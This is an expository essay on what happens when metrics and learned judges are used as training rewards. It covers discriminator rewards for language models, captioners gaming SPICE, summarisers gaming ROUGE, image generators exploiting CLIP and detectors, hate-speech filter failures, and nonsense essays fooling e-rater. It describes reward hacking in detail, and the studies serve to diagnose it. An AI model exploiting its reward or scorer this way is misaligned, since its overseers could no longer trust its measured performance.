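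Proving that a particular generator passes them all would also be very hard. Chen and colleagues show that such a proof, even for a quite restricted family of discriminators, would bring a major breakthrough in the theory of computation. So designers know from the reply when a difference from the target wouldn't matter, but they have no practical way to confirm that their generator meets that condition.

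### Discriminators as rewards for language models

In 2026 several groups used discriminators to train language models on tasks where good examples are easier to collect than reliable scores. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), the generator reasons about a question and then answers it. The discriminator, a second language model, sees the question and the answer but not the reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from a set of reference answers. This probability is the generator's only reward. The discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest answers.

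The researchers hoped the judge would find progressively deeper differences. In multiplication, for instance, a judge might first learn that wrong answers often have too few digits. Once the generator gets the length right, that clue becomes useless and the judge has to find another, such as a wrong last digit. A judge with too little capacity would stop finding new clues while many answers were still wrong.

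They first tried three tasks with checkable answers, and used the correctness checks only to measure progress. Generators trained against judges with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters multiplied four-digit numbers as accurately as generators trained directly on correctness. In the second task, the model had to write a line of code that combined given numbers to reach a target. After 4,000 steps, the generator trained against a 32-billion-parameter judge did better than generators trained with an exact correctness reward. Training directly on the reference answers reached only about 45 per cent. The third task, working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure, gave similar results.

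Bou and colleagues kept the generator and the training settings fixed while they varied the judge, so the better results with larger judges are good evidence that the judge's capacity matters. The comparison with exact rewards is less fair, because they trained their own method for longer. These tasks also don't test whether the generator's outputs become less varied, since a multiplication problem has only one right answer. They did report that outputs stayed varied when they trained a model to write scientific abstracts. All the reference abstracts were biomedical, and the generator learned to write about biomedicine although its instructions never mentioned the subject.

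*GLARE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminator smaller than its generator. The 7-billion-parameter generator continues a meeting transcript, given the discussion so far and a question the participants have not settled. A 3-billion-parameter discriminator learns to rank the real continuation above several generated ones, and its score becomes the generator's reward. The smaller model takes less compute to run, and the researchers also wanted to keep it from getting too far ahead of the generator. A discriminator that is too good at spotting generated text can give all of it very low scores, which may do little to distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

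When they tried a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, its training loss fell faster and much further than the smaller one's. This supports the worry that it would improve faster than the generator, but they don't report whether the generator ended up better or worse. Bou and colleagues' results suggest that larger judges are better, though these researchers also limited how fast the judge could improve. They skipped its updates whenever its recent accuracy rose above a threshold, but still forced an occasional update to keep it current. A designer can therefore slow a judge's learning without shrinking it, which would also limit what it could eventually learn to detect.

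Both groups kept retraining the discriminator, and Huang and colleagues also tried leaving it fixed. The generator learned to exploit the fixed discriminator, which then scored generated continuations well above real ones, and training collapsed. With retraining, human evaluators preferred the new model's continuations to those of the model it started from in 62 per cent of comparisons for usefulness and 69 per cent for resemblance to a real meeting. Against what people had actually said, they preferred the new model's continuations in 28 per cent of comparisons for usefulness and 17 per cent for resemblance. The evaluators knew roughly how the real meeting had gone, which may have favoured the real transcripts.

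A discriminator can also supplement an exact check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) observes that a reward for correct answers leaves much of an answer's quality unconstrained, and adds a discriminator that rewards closeness to human demonstrations. This can cover qualities that nobody specified in advance, but only if the demonstrations have those qualities and the discriminator has enough capacity to detect them.

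## Training on metrics that ignore grammar or word order

A discriminator can learn to detect new ways a generator fools it, but most metrics for text and images stay fixed during training. Researchers designed many of these metrics to rank finished systems, then used them as rewards because they agreed well with human ratings and cost far less. In image captioning, for example, one metric ranked systems well but worked badly as a training reward.

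### How SPICE scores a caption

Older metrics, such as BLEU, count the runs of words that a caption shares with human captions of the same picture. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) shows how this can mislead. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" score as similar because they share five words in a row.

SPICE, the metric they proposed, compares what the captions claim about the picture:

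1. A parser works out the grammatical links between the words in a caption.
2. A set of rules turns these links into a scene graph, which records the objects, their attributes and the relations between them.
3. A program lists the contents of the graph as separate claims. The tennis caption makes six: there is a girl, there is a court, the girl is young, the girl is standing, the court is a tennis court, and the girl is on top of the court.
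4. The program merges the graphs of the human captions into one and counts how many claims match, allowing for synonyms.

The score is the F-score, which balances the share of the caption's claims that match against the share of the human claims that it covers. If a caption makes c claims, the human captions make r, and m of them match, this simplifies to

SPICE = 2m/(c + r)

Against the six claims above, "a girl on top of a court" makes three claims, all correct, and scores 6/9, or 0.67.

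Once the parser has built the graph, the caption's wording no longer affects the score. A clumsy or ungrammatical caption scores as well as a fluent one if the parser extracts the same claims from both. Anderson and colleagues warned that someone could game the metric by writing captions that listed objects and relations with no regard for grammar, and suggested adding a measure of fluency where captions might not be well formed.

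SPICE nevertheless matched human judgments much better than rival metrics. In a 2015 contest based on COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, people rated captions from 15 systems and from human writers. Across these 16 sources, SPICE scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of captions that people thought at least as good as a human's. The correlation was 0.43 for CIDEr, a metric that counts shared runs of words but gives more weight to unusual ones, and 0.05 for BLEU in its usual form.

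### What happened when SPICE became the reward

In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2017), Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained a captioning model directly on SPICE. The model first learned to imitate human captions. It then wrote captions word by word, and the researchers estimated the value of each word by completing the caption several times and averaging the scores. Training made words that led to higher scores more likely.

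The captions became long and repetitive. The model trained only by imitation described a photograph of a red and yellow fire truck as a red and white bus driving down the street, which is wrong but readable. The model trained on SPICE also saw a bus, and its caption included "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". All four of its published examples reach the 30-word limit, and three of them stop mid-phrase.

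The formula helps explain the length. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is more than half the current score. Suppose the human captions make 20 claims between them, and the model's caption makes five, three of which match. Its score is 6/25, or 0.24, so adding any claim with more than a 12 per cent chance of matching raises the expected score. Repetition doesn't lower the score, because SPICE keeps only one entry for each kind of object, so saying three times that a bus is on the street counts as one claim. Longer captions could score higher, and the training objective had no KL penalty, so nothing preserved the base model's fluency.

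Liu and colleagues concluded that a good captioning metric must meet two criteria:

- captions that people consider good should score high;
- captions that score high should be ones that people consider good.

SPICE met the first but not the second. The contest could test the second only on captions that existed in 2015. Most captioning systems then learned by imitation, so their captions probably differed much more in accuracy than in grammar, and ignoring grammar did a metric little harm.

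### Adding CIDEr

To make fluency count, Liu and colleagues added SPICE and CIDEr with equal weight and called the sum SPIDEr. CIDEr represents each caption as a vector of weighted short word sequences and measures how closely two captions' vectors point in the same direction. A caption that keeps repeating "with a bus" gives that phrase far more weight than a human caption would, which usually lowers its score. With SPIDEr as the reward, the model captioned the fire truck "a red fire truck is on a city street".

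The researchers then asked people to rate captions of 492 photographs as bad, okay, good or excellent, with three raters per caption, and counted everything above "bad" as acceptable. The model trained by imitation produced acceptable captions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for human writers on a separate sample. Training on SPIDEr gave significantly better captions than imitation alone. It also beat training on a mixture of four older metrics, including CIDEr and BLEU, by 4 percentage points, although the SPIDEr model scored lower than the mixture model on all seven standard measures the researchers reported.

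Four points is only about 20 captions, but a statistical test suggested that the difference between the two models was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014). The evidence against training on SPICE alone is less exact, because the researchers thought that model's captions were so poor that they left it out of the rating study and never measured how many of them people would reject. SPIDEr did much better on the second criterion but didn't fully meet it, because its captions still fell far short of the human ones.

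### Summaries trained on ROUGE

A case from the same year has human ratings from before and after training. The ROUGE metrics compare a summary with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. These metrics check word order only partly, as does BLEU, which can give thousands of rearrangements of a sentence the same score.

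Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, compared three ways of training a model to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The first was likelihood training, in which the model learns to predict each next word of a human summary. The second started from that model and used ROUGE-L as a reward. For each article, the model generated one summary by choosing the most likely word at every step and another by sampling. If the sampled summary had the higher ROUGE-L score, training made it more likely, and otherwise less likely. The third combined the two objectives.

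People who did not know which model wrote each summary then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the least readable summaries. It also did worst on relevance, which is how well a summary captured the important parts of the article and what ROUGE is supposed to measure. Its summary of a Formula 1 report began with two clear sentences about the driver Jenson Button, then broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "To lead 2,000 laps", followed by stray words and full stops. That summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood model's summary of the same article.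 When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

The combined objective minimises

L = γ · L_reward + (1 − γ) · L_likelihood

with γ = 0.9984. The tiny weight on likelihood is misleading, because the two terms have very different sizes. The likelihood term asks how probable each word of a human summary is, given the words before it, so it penalises a model that forgets how sentences go. It works rather like a KL penalty, except that it pulls the model towards human writing instead of towards the base model. On New York Times articles the repair cost almost nothing in ROUGE-1, which was 47.03 with both objectives and 47.22 with the reward alone.

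Training on both ROUGE and likelihood didn't make the summaries reliable. In the Formula 1 example, the combined model wrote readable sentences, but one described Button as someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article doesn't say. Neither ROUGE nor likelihood measures whether a summary's claims match the article.

A follow-up, *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), suggests that using ROUGE as both the reward and the test amplifies its faults, because the model can raise its score by giving up what it learned from likelihood training. The paper gave ROUGE less weight in the reward and added measures of how well a program could answer questions about the article using only the summary. Human raters found the new summaries significantly more relevant.

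### How CLIP matches pictures with text

Designers of image generators need a judge that can compare a picture with a written prompt. For years the usual choice was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or a model built on it. CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, u, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, v. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

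score = (u · v)/(|u| |v|)

CLIP learned from pictures and captions collected from the web. In each training step, it received a batch of pictures and their captions and had to match each picture to its caption.

Matching captions with pictures rarely requires grammar. If only one picture in the batch shows a horse and grass, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find it. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in the captions of two standard datasets. Most of the models they tried, including CLIP, still matched captions with pictures nearly as well as before, so the usual tests had not detected the models' insensitivity to word order.

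They then built harder tests, in which the wrong captions use the same words as the right one. Given a picture of a horse eating grass, a model had to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose correctly 63 per cent of the time on relations like this one, where guessing would give 50. It scored 62 per cent when the wrong caption swapped the attributes of two objects, such as a crouched cat and an open door. In a third test, the model had to pick the original caption over four scrambled versions of it. CLIP did so 46 per cent of the time on one dataset and 59 per cent on the other, where guessing would give 20. CLIP is therefore sensitive to word order, but only weakly.

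The fault looks like that of the bracket classifiers, which learned to count brackets rather than check their nesting because their training data never separated the two. Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied the corresponding fix by training CLIP further on captions with swapped nouns, verbs or adjectives, and on pictures that closely resembled each other. Accuracy rose from 63 to 81 per cent on relations and from 62 to 71 per cent on attributes, and reached 86 and 91 per cent on the two scrambling tests. Some of the gain may come from recognising odd captions without using the picture, since a caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" is implausible on its own.

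Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP records which colour belongs to which object in both pictures and text, but loses this information when it compares the two. They used artificial scenes with two objects, so that neither caption was more plausible than the other. CLIP chose correctly between captions such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle" only 50 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. They also trained simple classifiers to name the colour of a given object, a test on which guessing would be right 12 per cent of the time. A classifier that used only CLIP's list of numbers for the picture was right 96 per cent of the time on one dataset, and one that used only the list for the text was always right.

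Both lists therefore record which colour belongs to which object, but the comparison between them doesn't use this information. Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching by training one linear transformation of the text's numbers, without changing either network. A designer who saw only the original 50 per cent result might have concluded that CLIP needed replacing. However, *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that models of this type also handle negation, counting and spatial relations unreliably.

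### Image generators trained on CLIP

A generator trained mainly on CLIP's score can get better at arranging objects, although such training might be expected to teach it only which objects to draw. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Show-o, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, with mainly CLIP's score as the reward and no KL penalty in the final version. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for, the share of pictures with objects in the right positions rose from 11 to 35 per cent, and the share with the right colours on the right objects rose from 28 to 59 per cent.

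Much of this improvement could come from drawing all the objects in the prompt. A picture can't put a dog to the left of a chair if it has no chair, and CLIP is good at noticing missing objects. On prompts that asked only for two objects, Show-o's success rate rose from 52 to 90 per cent. If Show-o had placed and coloured the objects only as well as before whenever both were present, that rise would have lifted its score for positions to about 19 per cent and its score for colours to about 48. This would account for a third of the gain in positions and two thirds of the gain in colours. The estimate is rough because the three tests use different prompts. Some of the remaining gain may come from CLIP's weak sensitivity to arrangement, since a judge that is right 62 per cent of the time still pushes the generator in the right direction on average.

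*T2I-R1* (2025) compares several rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro-7B. The first is a preference model trained on people's choices between pictures. The second is an object detector, which finds the objects named in the prompt and, if the prompt mentions a position, checks where they are. The third is a model that answers questions about the picture. For "a red dog and a yellow cat", the questions are "a red dog?" and "a yellow cat?", and the reward is the average probability the model gives to "yes". The fourth is a similar model that reads the whole prompt and judges whether the picture matches it. The table gives scores between 0 and 1 on a benchmark for complex prompts.

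| Reward | Colours | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Human preference model | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Object detector | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Answers to questions | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Whole-prompt judge | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| First three together | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| All four together | 0.76 | 0.28 |

The preference model improved colours a lot but spatial relations very little, while the detector's effect was closer to the opposite. The detector still raised the colour score by ten points, although it never checks colour. *T2I-R1* attributes this to pictures containing the required objects more often, the same explanation as for part of Show-o's gain. Adding the fourth judge to the other three lowered both the colour and spatial scores.

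### Better judges and distorted pictures

A generator can follow the prompt more closely while its pictures get worse in other ways. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a smaller Janus-Pro model for about 3,000 steps on one reward at a time. When the reward came from an object detector or a whole-prompt judge, the model drew simple scenes with the objects in the middle, and scores for visual appeal fell. When the reward came from HPS, a version of CLIP adjusted to predict human preferences, the model made vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched the prompts less well, and scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

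Training on each reward also produced distorted objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one as distorted and the other as sound. HPS scored the sound picture higher in 108 pairs and the distorted one higher in 94, little better than chance. A bent racket is still recognisable as a racket, so the detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

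They then built a judge for this fault alone. They instructed a general model that reads pictures and text to look for unrealistic distortions, and a program refined the wording using about 200 labelled pictures. The new judge preferred the undistorted picture in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to the HPS reward raised the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its visual appeal score from 0.61 to 0.55. The untrained generator had scored only 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for appeal, so training on HPS alone had already improved both scores.

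Other recent judges focus on layout. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that preference models, including newer ones built on larger vision-language models, often miss complex relations among several objects, and trains a specialised reward model to judge them. *SpatialReward* (2026) breaks the prompt into separate requirements and checks them with specialised vision models. It judged spatial relations better than existing reward models did, and generators trained on it improved without losing overall picture quality. Many developers stop training before the pictures deteriorate, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that early stopping doesn't remove the cause of the deterioration.

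### Why a high correlation gave no warning

A small calculation shows how SPICE could correlate so well with human ratings and still fail as a reward. Suppose people's rating of a caption is the sum of its accuracy and its fluency, and a metric measures only accuracy. Suppose also that, among existing captions, accuracy and fluency are independent, with standard deviations of 2 points and 0.5 points. The metric's correlation with the ratings is then 2/√(2² + 0.5²), or about 0.97. If training raises accuracy by 1 point and lowers fluency by 4, the metric rises by 1 point while the rating falls by 3.

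A metric that measured both qualities perfectly would have had a correlation of 1 on the original captions, barely higher than 0.97. Collecting more captions of the same kind would have made both figures more precise without showing what happens when fluency collapses. A correlation measured on existing outputs describes how those outputs differ from each other, and optimisation can produce outputs that differ in new ways. To find out what high-scoring outputs look like after training, someone has to train a generator and look at its outputs. For ROUGE, ratings of summaries of 100 articles were enough to reveal the problem.

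## Keyword detectors and essay scorers

Word order matters even more in moderation than in captioning, because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a message about a group of people. The simplest moderation filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights in a message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Insults get large positive weights, and most other words get weights near zero.

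### Four sentences that defeat any set of word weights

Take these four sentences:

1. Immigrants deserve respect.
2. Immigrants deserve contempt.
3. Immigrants never deserve respect.
4. Immigrants never deserve contempt.

The filter should block sentences 2 and 3 and pass 1 and 4. But 2 and 3 together contain exactly the same words as 1 and 4 together, so the two pairs have the same total weight, whatever the weights are. If the filter were right about all four, 2 and 3 would total more than twice the threshold and 1 and 4 would not, which is impossible. This is the same kind of expressivity gap that prevents the filter from representing the rule "use exactly one of these two words".

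The designer can get three of the four sentences right and choose which kind of mistake to make on the remaining one. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, "contempt" and "never" each have a weight of 1, and the other words have a weight of 0. The filter then blocks sentence 4, which is harmless. If "never" has a weight of −1 instead, the filter passes sentence 3, which is harmful.

Adding weights for pairs of neighbouring words doesn't help, because the pairs balance in the same way. Runs of three words do help, since only sentence 4 contains "never deserve contempt". But in "Nobody should ever claim that immigrants deserve contempt", the negation is much further from the insult. A filter needs longer runs to catch that negation, and most long runs are too rare for it to learn weights for them.

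Quotation causes the same problem, since replacing "never" with the opening "It is wrong to say that" also reverses the verdict, and the totals still balance. A filter that adds up words also can't identify who is being insulted. "Racists are scum, not immigrants" and "Immigrants are scum, not racists" contain the same words, so no rule based on word counts can separate them.

A neural network that reads the words in order doesn't have this gap, but it may still learn to behave like a keyword filter, just as some of the bracket classifiers learned only to count.

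### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built 3,728 short test cases to find out which kinds of sentence hate speech detectors get wrong. They chose the kinds after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. The cases are divided into 29 tests, of which 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants".

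The researchers tested four detectors. Two were copies of BERT, a Google language model, which they had trained on different collections of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table gives the percentage of cases each classified correctly.

| Test cases | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
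|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with a negated positive statement | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Harmless, with a negated hateful statement | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

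Perspective did best overall, but it classified only 5 of the 133 negated hateful statements, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", as harmless. A filter that blocked nothing would get a perfect score on these statements. SiftNinja passed nearly all of them because it passed almost everything, including 91 per cent of the hateful cases.

Perspective made mistakes in both directions with slurs, passing 34 per cent of the sentences that used a slur hatefully and blocking 72 per cent of those in which members of a group used a slur about themselves in a friendly way. It did much better with swearing, correctly classifying at least 98 per cent of both hateful and harmless cases. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors can distinguish between uses of the same word. But the hateful example they give names a group and the harmless one doesn't, so a filter that adds up word weights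 could also tell them apart.

The two BERT models share a design, so differences between them must come largely from their training. On sentences that were identical except for the group they named, the first model was right 35 per cent of the time for women and around 70 per cent for every other group. The second did worst on disabled people, at 37 per cent. Both nearly always failed on negated hate, which could be due to a gap in the data or a limit of the design. Röttger and colleagues suggest training on more examples of negated hate and counter-speech, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

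### Commercial filters in 2024

HateCheck measures how often a detector fails on each kind of sentence, but not how common those sentences are. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used larger collections of text to audit five commercial services from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. The audit sent more than five million queries in 2024.

Perspective's main type of error depended on the text. On ToxiGen, which contains mostly implicit hate and harmless statements about the same groups, it missed 75.4 per cent of the hate and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless text. On HateXplain, which contains short and more explicit posts, it missed 20.6 per cent of the hate and wrongly flagged 42.3 per cent of the harmless text.

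To see which words were responsible, the researchers hid words in misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. Words such as "gay" and "jews" raised OpenAI's hate scores for harmless texts, while "lucky" and "health" lowered them for hateful texts. In HateXplain, 85 per cent of the sentences that contained a neutral word for a marginalised group were labelled as hate. A detector trained on similar data can raise its accuracy by treating the group's name as a sign of hate, and it will then flag harmless sentences about that group.

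Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of 928 false alarms and recorded a likely cause for each. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for up to 27 per cent of the causes, counter-speech for 6 to 9 per cent (depending on the service), and negation for at most 5 per cent. Negation may therefore cause fewer errors in practice than HateCheck's results suggest. These rates describe existing text, though, and senders who adapt to a filter can change them.

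### Language models as moderators

General language models have made the largest gains on negation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested Llama-3, Flan-T5 and Mistral on HateCheck with various definitions of hate speech. On negated hateful statements, Llama-3 was wrong 37 per cent of the time and Flan-T5 22 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for Perspective in 2020. But all three models still misclassified 77 to 94 per cent of the counter-speech that quoted hate.

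Models from 2026 do far better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four inexpensive models from Chinese companies. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, was between 95.3 and 96.6 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for Perspective in 2020. Wang and Song don't report negated hate separately, but the most accurate model made so few mistakes on harmless text that, even if all of them were on negated hate, it must have got at least about 40 per cent of those cases right.

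MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the least accurate of the four, misclassified 27 of the 173 cases of quoted counter-speech. In these cases, its explanations mentioned the quotation marks but still counted the quoted words against the text. The model evidently detected that the words were quoted but gave this too little weight, a different fault from the one in the four-sentence example.

The newer models also show an old bias. Hy4 Preview classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful, but the same sentence about women as dislike of one individual. Across sentences that differed only in the group, it missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other groups. Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap fell to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.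 The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants when given it. Its explanations sometimes cited this omission.

Giving a model a written rule may help less than training it to apply the rule. At Meta, Liu and colleagues included the written policy in each prompt and also trained the models by reinforcement learning. With this training, a few hundred labelled examples often worked as well as tens of thousands did in ordinary supervised training.

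Filters that screen chatbot requests face a similar problem with alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested one filter on harmless prompts, including a pupil's question about how not to "bomb" a school test. The filter wrongly flagged 4 per cent of them.

High scores on HateCheck may overstate the progress, because its cases are short and in English, and newer models may have trained on them in the years they have been public. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies the same method to Southeast Asian languages. In one set of its tests, each of twelve models recognised at least 71 per cent of the hateful sentences with swearing, but none recognised more than 42 per cent of those with slurs.

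### Training a language model on a toxicity score

A filter's mistakes can spread further when its scores decide what a language model learns or writes. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, studied this at DeepMind with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. In one method, they removed web pages with high Perspective scores from the training data, keeping 22 per cent in the strictest version. In another, they had the model write up to four continuations of a prompt and kept the first that a separate toxicity classifier scored very low, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified.

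The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt got a Perspective score above 0.5.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 41% | 17% |
| Filtering of outputs | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

Human raters also found the new outputs less toxic, so the improvement was real. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the outputs that still scored very high to be harmless. Suppose a model writes 100 toxic texts and 20 harmless ones that all score high. If an intervention removes 95 of the toxic texts but only 10 of the harmless ones, two thirds of the remaining high scores are false alarms. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further could mainly teach a model to avoid such words.

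Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text, which raised its loss, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of a text. With the strictest filtering, loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52 on the most toxic web pages, as intended, but also from 2.30 to 2.47 on the least toxic ones. Overall, the model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

Filtering hurt the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but afterwards it did worse on the sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans started with a lower loss than text about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but its loss rose the most of any ethnic group. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets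 in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), a parallel study, found the same pattern for African-American English.

The score was also misleading as a measure of the filtered model's own writing. When the prompts were tweets in African-American English, at least one continuation scored as toxic 22 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for white-aligned English. Human raters found similar, low levels of toxicity in both sets of continuations.

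Even the loss figures can hide a lot of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

−(1/n) · ln ε

If a filter discarded 99 per cent of everything a model writes about women, a 100-token text about women could become 100 times rarer, yet its loss per token would rise by no more than 0.046. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore weak evidence of fairness, although a large gap is evidence of bias.

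### What essay scorers count

Automatic essay scoring began in the 1960s with Ellis Page, who proposed estimating qualities that a computer couldn't measure from ones it could. A high share of uncommon words, for example, might indicate good word choice. The best-known modern system is e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admissions test.

As Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, explain, e-rater computes a list of features and combines them by linear regression, a weighted sum fitted to predict an essay's score. The features include:

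- errors in grammar, usage and mechanics such as spelling;
- how rare and how long the words are;
- variety of sentence structure;
- development and organisation, which e-rater estimates from the number and length of an essay's parts.

A 2016 version added measures of coherence and overall grammaticality. None of the features checks whether an argument is sound or a statement is true. The features can still predict human marks well on ordinary essays, because students who write long, varied and correct prose usually also have something to say.

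### Essays that mean nothing

Les Perelman, a retired director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to break that link. In 2014, he and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL generator, which turns up to three keywords into an essay that looks grammatical but has no meaning. One begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life."

In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports that all 38 such essays submitted to ETS's practice website for the GRE scored between 4 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 6. Sixteen got a 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long. His web page about the project, *BABEL Generator*, mentions another essay that e-rater scored 0 as off topic, with a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

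Cahill, of ETS, and her co-authors confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for five kinds of test question, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version lowered many of the scores to 3, but the scores didn't change on one task from a test of English proficiency.

### The test maker's reply

Cahill and colleagues reply that students are unlikely to write such incoherent text in an exam. They add that in high-stakes tests, an essay goes to another human rater if its machine and human scores are far apart, and ETS typically discards the machine's score. Perelman's practice essays had no human rater.

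They also built a detector using a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. In a test on 41,260 essays, it separated BABEL essays from real ones without error. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real examinations, it flagged no more than 90, and human raters had given all but one of those the lowest score or marked them unscorable.

The detector used the same features as the scorer. BABEL's words were so rare that the measured sophistication of its vocabulary didn't overlap with that of real essays. A weighted sum with a positive weight for rare words gives an essay more credit the rarer its words are, while a decision tree can learn that words beyond a certain rarity are a bad sign. So e-rater's features already contained enough information to catch these essays, but its scoring formula couldn't use it. An essay with a normal number of long words and no argument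 would still have ordinary values on the features both systems use.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general test, which averages the similarity in meaning between every pair of words in an essay. BABEL essays scored lower than the other essays on all five tasks, though the two groups overlapped considerably on one. Because the average covers all pairs, randomly rearranging the words of a sensible essay wouldn't change the score.

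Perelman agrees that candidates can't use BABEL in an examination, so he says the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist. He meant BABEL as an extreme demonstration. He worries that students will learn to pad their essays and memorise long words, which the detector would probably miss, and that teachers will train them to do it.

The evidence on milder tricks is mixed. In a 2014 study, ETS researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80 and 90 per cent of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that this changes only ten words in a 200-word essay. He points to earlier ETS research in which e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. The ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be part of the reason, since e-rater would reward a well-written memorised passage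 even if it didn't fit the question. Memorising passages is closer to what real candidates do than using BABEL is.

### Language models as scorers and writers

A language model that marks essays reads the words in order, so it has the information needed to detect that a BABEL essay makes no sense. The gains on HateCheck suggest that current models would use that information, but the BABEL experiments tested scorers from the 2010s, so they don't show how well language models would do. A model can also read the whole text and still weigh its features badly. The language-model judge that rewarded a preamble full of keywords had received the whole explanation, and many such judges favor longer answers.

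Language models have also made students less likely to cheat with nonsense. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten models write GRE essays, which human raters and e-rater then scored. GPT-4o's essays averaged 4.67 out of 6. Unlike BABEL's essays, these are coherent, so a nonsense detector won't catch them. If the mark is meant to show what a student can do, the scorer now misses who wrote the essay. ETS says the problem matters most for unsupervised writing, since supervised tests can restrict access to AI tools.

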